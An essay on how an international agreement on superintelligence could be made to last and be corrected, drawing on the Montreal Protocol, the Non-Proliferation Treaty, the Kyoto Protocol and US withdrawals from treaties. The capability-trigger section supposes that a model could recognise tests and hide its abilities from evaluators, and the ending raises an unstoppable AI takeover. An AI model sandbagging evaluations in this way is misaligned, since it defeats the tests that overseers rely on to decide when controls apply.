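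Some subjects are easier to forecast than others. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. The researchers chose both subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a good chance.

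AI changes quickly. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This was only one question, asked three years ahead, and forecasters can also overestimate progress, but the result gives little reason to trust anyone's predicted date for superintelligence.

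Long-term targets work best for things that change slowly or that people will always want. A target for child deaths in 2045 would still make sense if the forecast behind it was wrong, and a rule that no AI may launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how much computing AI needs. But a limit on computing power might stop making sense if its forecast was wrong. At the rate that MIRI's researchers cite, the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. After ten years, a model that once took 10^24 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 chip can do in under five hours. After forty years it would take about 80,000 operations, so the trend must end at some point, but nobody knows when.

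### How the Montreal Protocol lasted

Some international efforts last for decades, but many don't. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in *Death of International Organizations* (2020) that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015. Julia Gray studied economic organisations in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) and classed nearly four in ten as "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their aims.

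The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is one of the best examples of an international effort that lasted and worked. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and in 1985 British scientists reported that it was thinning sharply over Antarctica each spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments adopted the protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled exactly how CFCs caused the thinning.

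The first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak. Rich countries promised to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, which would only have slowed the damage to the ozone layer. The protocol succeeded because its members could strengthen it. A two-thirds vote is enough to tighten the limit on a chemical it already covers, as long as the majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The new limit then binds every member without further ratification. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They have always decided by consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a reluctant government a reason to compromise. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

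Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon after the fund was agreed. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that manages the fund. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* lists the World Bank and three UN agencies among those that carry out its projects.

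Finally, members get regular advice from panels of scientists and engineers. A scientific panel assesses the ozone layer every three or four years and warns governments about new problems, according to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). A technical panel estimates how much money the fund will need, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Independent measurements can also expose cheating. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Other scientists traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell.

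By November 2026 the treaty's members had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to its Ozone Secretariat. But the ozone layer heals slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continued, it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). In 2025 NASA and NOAA expected Antarctic recovery in the late 2060s (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

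If the 2066 projection is right, governments will have kept the effort going for 79 years, including discouraging ones such as 2026, when the ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to unusual weather and reported that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had still been what they were in 2000. Without a long record of measurements, officials might have concluded that the treaty had stopped working.

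The treaty still has problems. In Kigali in November 2026, members could not agree on new monitoring stations, mainly for the Global South. They renewed the fund at $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. The new total includes $335 million carried over.

CFCs were also an easier problem than AI. Chemical companies could make money from the substitutes, and a country that gave up CFCs did not become weaker than its neighbours. Nobody yet has a substitute for superintelligence that offers the same profits and military power without the danger.

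### A treaty that survives without agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which deals with military power, came into force in 1970 and has lasted 56 years. Governments originally gave it 25 years, then in 1995 chose to make it permanent rather than extend it for fixed periods. In return, the countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger review process and new promises on disarmament. Some of them have since regretted giving up the chance to withhold renewal until the nuclear powers did more to disarm.

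The latest five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document. The 2015 and 2022 reviews also failed, so the last success was in 2010 (*NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, proposed four versions of a text (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's failure to meet its obligations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Viet then asked for a procedural agreement to improve future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

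Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found that governments still voiced strong support for the treaty but did little to act on it. But *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, despite sixteen years of deadlock at its reviews.

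Both views can be right, because the treaty stays in force when a review fails. Its members can keep it without agreeing on anything new, but they can also put off fixing it indefinitely. A sixteen-year deadlock would be much more dangerous in a similar treaty on AI, because the technology would change so much in that time.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is permanent, but a member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

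### How the Kyoto Protocol weakened

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets, but only for 2008 to 2012. Rich countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and China and other developing countries had no targets.

Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016) that all 36 countries that took part fully met their targets, though nine of them had to buy credits for cuts made elsewhere. But much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990.

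The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty required a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. The penalty therefore worked only if the country stayed in and accepted a new target. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and left in 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

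Members of the Montreal Protocol could lose access to trade immediately, whereas a member of the Kyoto Protocol could escape its penalty by refusing the next set of targets. An AI agreement that punished cheating with stricter limits later would share Kyoto's weakness, especially if the cheating member expected to have superintelligence by then.

### When the most powerful member leaves

In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States also completed its withdrawal from the World Health Organization that month and left the Paris climate agreement for the second time.

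A country can reverse its decision to join an international body several times in 42 years, as the United States has done with UNESCO. It left at the end of 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026. UNESCO carried on each time, with less money. An agreement to limit advanced AI could not carry on in the same way, because China would have little reason to hold back while American companies were free to race. A few years of American absence could matter as much to such an agreement as a permanent departure.

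The Montreal Protocol was not among the 66. In 2022 the Senate approved its latest amendment, on the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs, by 69 votes to 27. American manufacturers had lobbied for it because they already made the next generation of refrigerants and wanted to sell them abroad. A treaty seems safer when powerful companies at home would lose money if their government left. AI companies that had already paid for safety tests might want their rivals to face the same costs, but they would have much less reason to defend a treaty that stopped them from selling their best models.

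### Permanent mistakes and temporary rules

Governments would be writing the first rules on strong AI when they knew least about it. If they made the agreement hard to change, as people usually try to do when they want one to last, it could preserve their mistakes.

The Montreal Protocol, for example, exempts CFCs and similar substances that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of this feedstock would escape into the air and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated typical emissions at 3.6 per cent and found that production had risen. If emissions stay at that share, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late. The exemption is still in place nearly forty years after 1987, even though the treaty is unusually easy to revise.

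A mistake about who gets special rights may be even harder to correct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the countries that tested a bomb before 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and could join only by giving up its weapons. A majority of members, including all five recognised nuclear powers, must agree to any amendment, so each of the five can block changes that would weaken its position. If an AI treaty let the two leading countries keep their most advanced systems and banned everyone else from building similar ones, those two could still be in charge in 2066, even if they had used their power badly.

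Rules that are easy to change can also be easy to revoke. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The order took effect without Congress, and President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Faggella wanted nations to keep revising their lists of good and bad futures as they learned more, so he would probably prefer temporary rules to permanent ones. But a rival nation that expects the rules to change soon has less reason to give anything up for them.

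### Designs that allow correction

The choice is partly about what should happen when governments can't agree:

| Design | Result if governments cannot agree | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | New START, the US-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons | A government that wants to escape only has to wait |
| Scheduled review by consensus | The old rule continues | Non-Proliferation Treaty | One government can block a repair |
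| Change by a large majority | The old rule continues | Limits under the Montreal Protocol | A government that loses the vote may leave |
| Capability trigger | A stricter rule starts when AI passes a test | AI companies' own safety policies | Everyone has to trust the test |

An expiry date can help governments accept a rule they are unsure about. It also forces them to reconsider the rule, and gives weaker countries a chance to ask for something in return for renewing it. But New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, although both countries had reason to fear an arms race. They had already used the one extension it allowed.

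Scheduled reviews are more useful when fresh evidence arrives beforehand and governments can act on it. The ozone panels report before members decide on new limits. The UN's AI Panel reports every year, which suits a fast-changing technology, but the governments that discuss its findings have no binding limits to adjust. The European Union's AI Act allows limited adjustment of this kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new law.

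With a capability trigger, governments do not need to guess when a danger will arise. They could agree now that if a model can attack a power grid without human help, its developer must lock it down and stop further training within thirty days. The rule would work equally well in 2028 or 2050. Governments that doubt the danger would also find this rule easier to accept than an immediate limit, because they would expect it never to apply.

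How well such a rule works depends on who runs the test. Suppose three laboratories each have an 80 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous model and a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If their errors are independent and at least two must agree, the chance of detection rises to about 90 per cent and that of a false alarm falls to about 3 per cent. But a model that could recognise tests and hide its abilities might fool all three at once, and the improvement would disappear. A government could also keep its most capable model away from the laboratories, so the rule needs inspectors as well.

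Different parts of an agreement can have different rules for how long they last and how they change. Duties to report accidents and admit inspectors could be permanent, because they are a fairly small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and governments need the information to correct the rest of the agreement. Governments could change technical thresholds by a large majority vote, on the advice of scientists. It is harder to decide whether a ban on a whole line of research should expire. Without an expiry date, an unnecessary ban could hold back new medicines for decades, and people would die waiting for them. With one, a single failed negotiation over renewal could end the ban and, if the danger is real, let somebody build a system that nobody can shut down. For superintelligence, a ban that continues until a large majority lifts it is probably safer, because governments can lift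 a ban late but may have no way to reverse a takeover.
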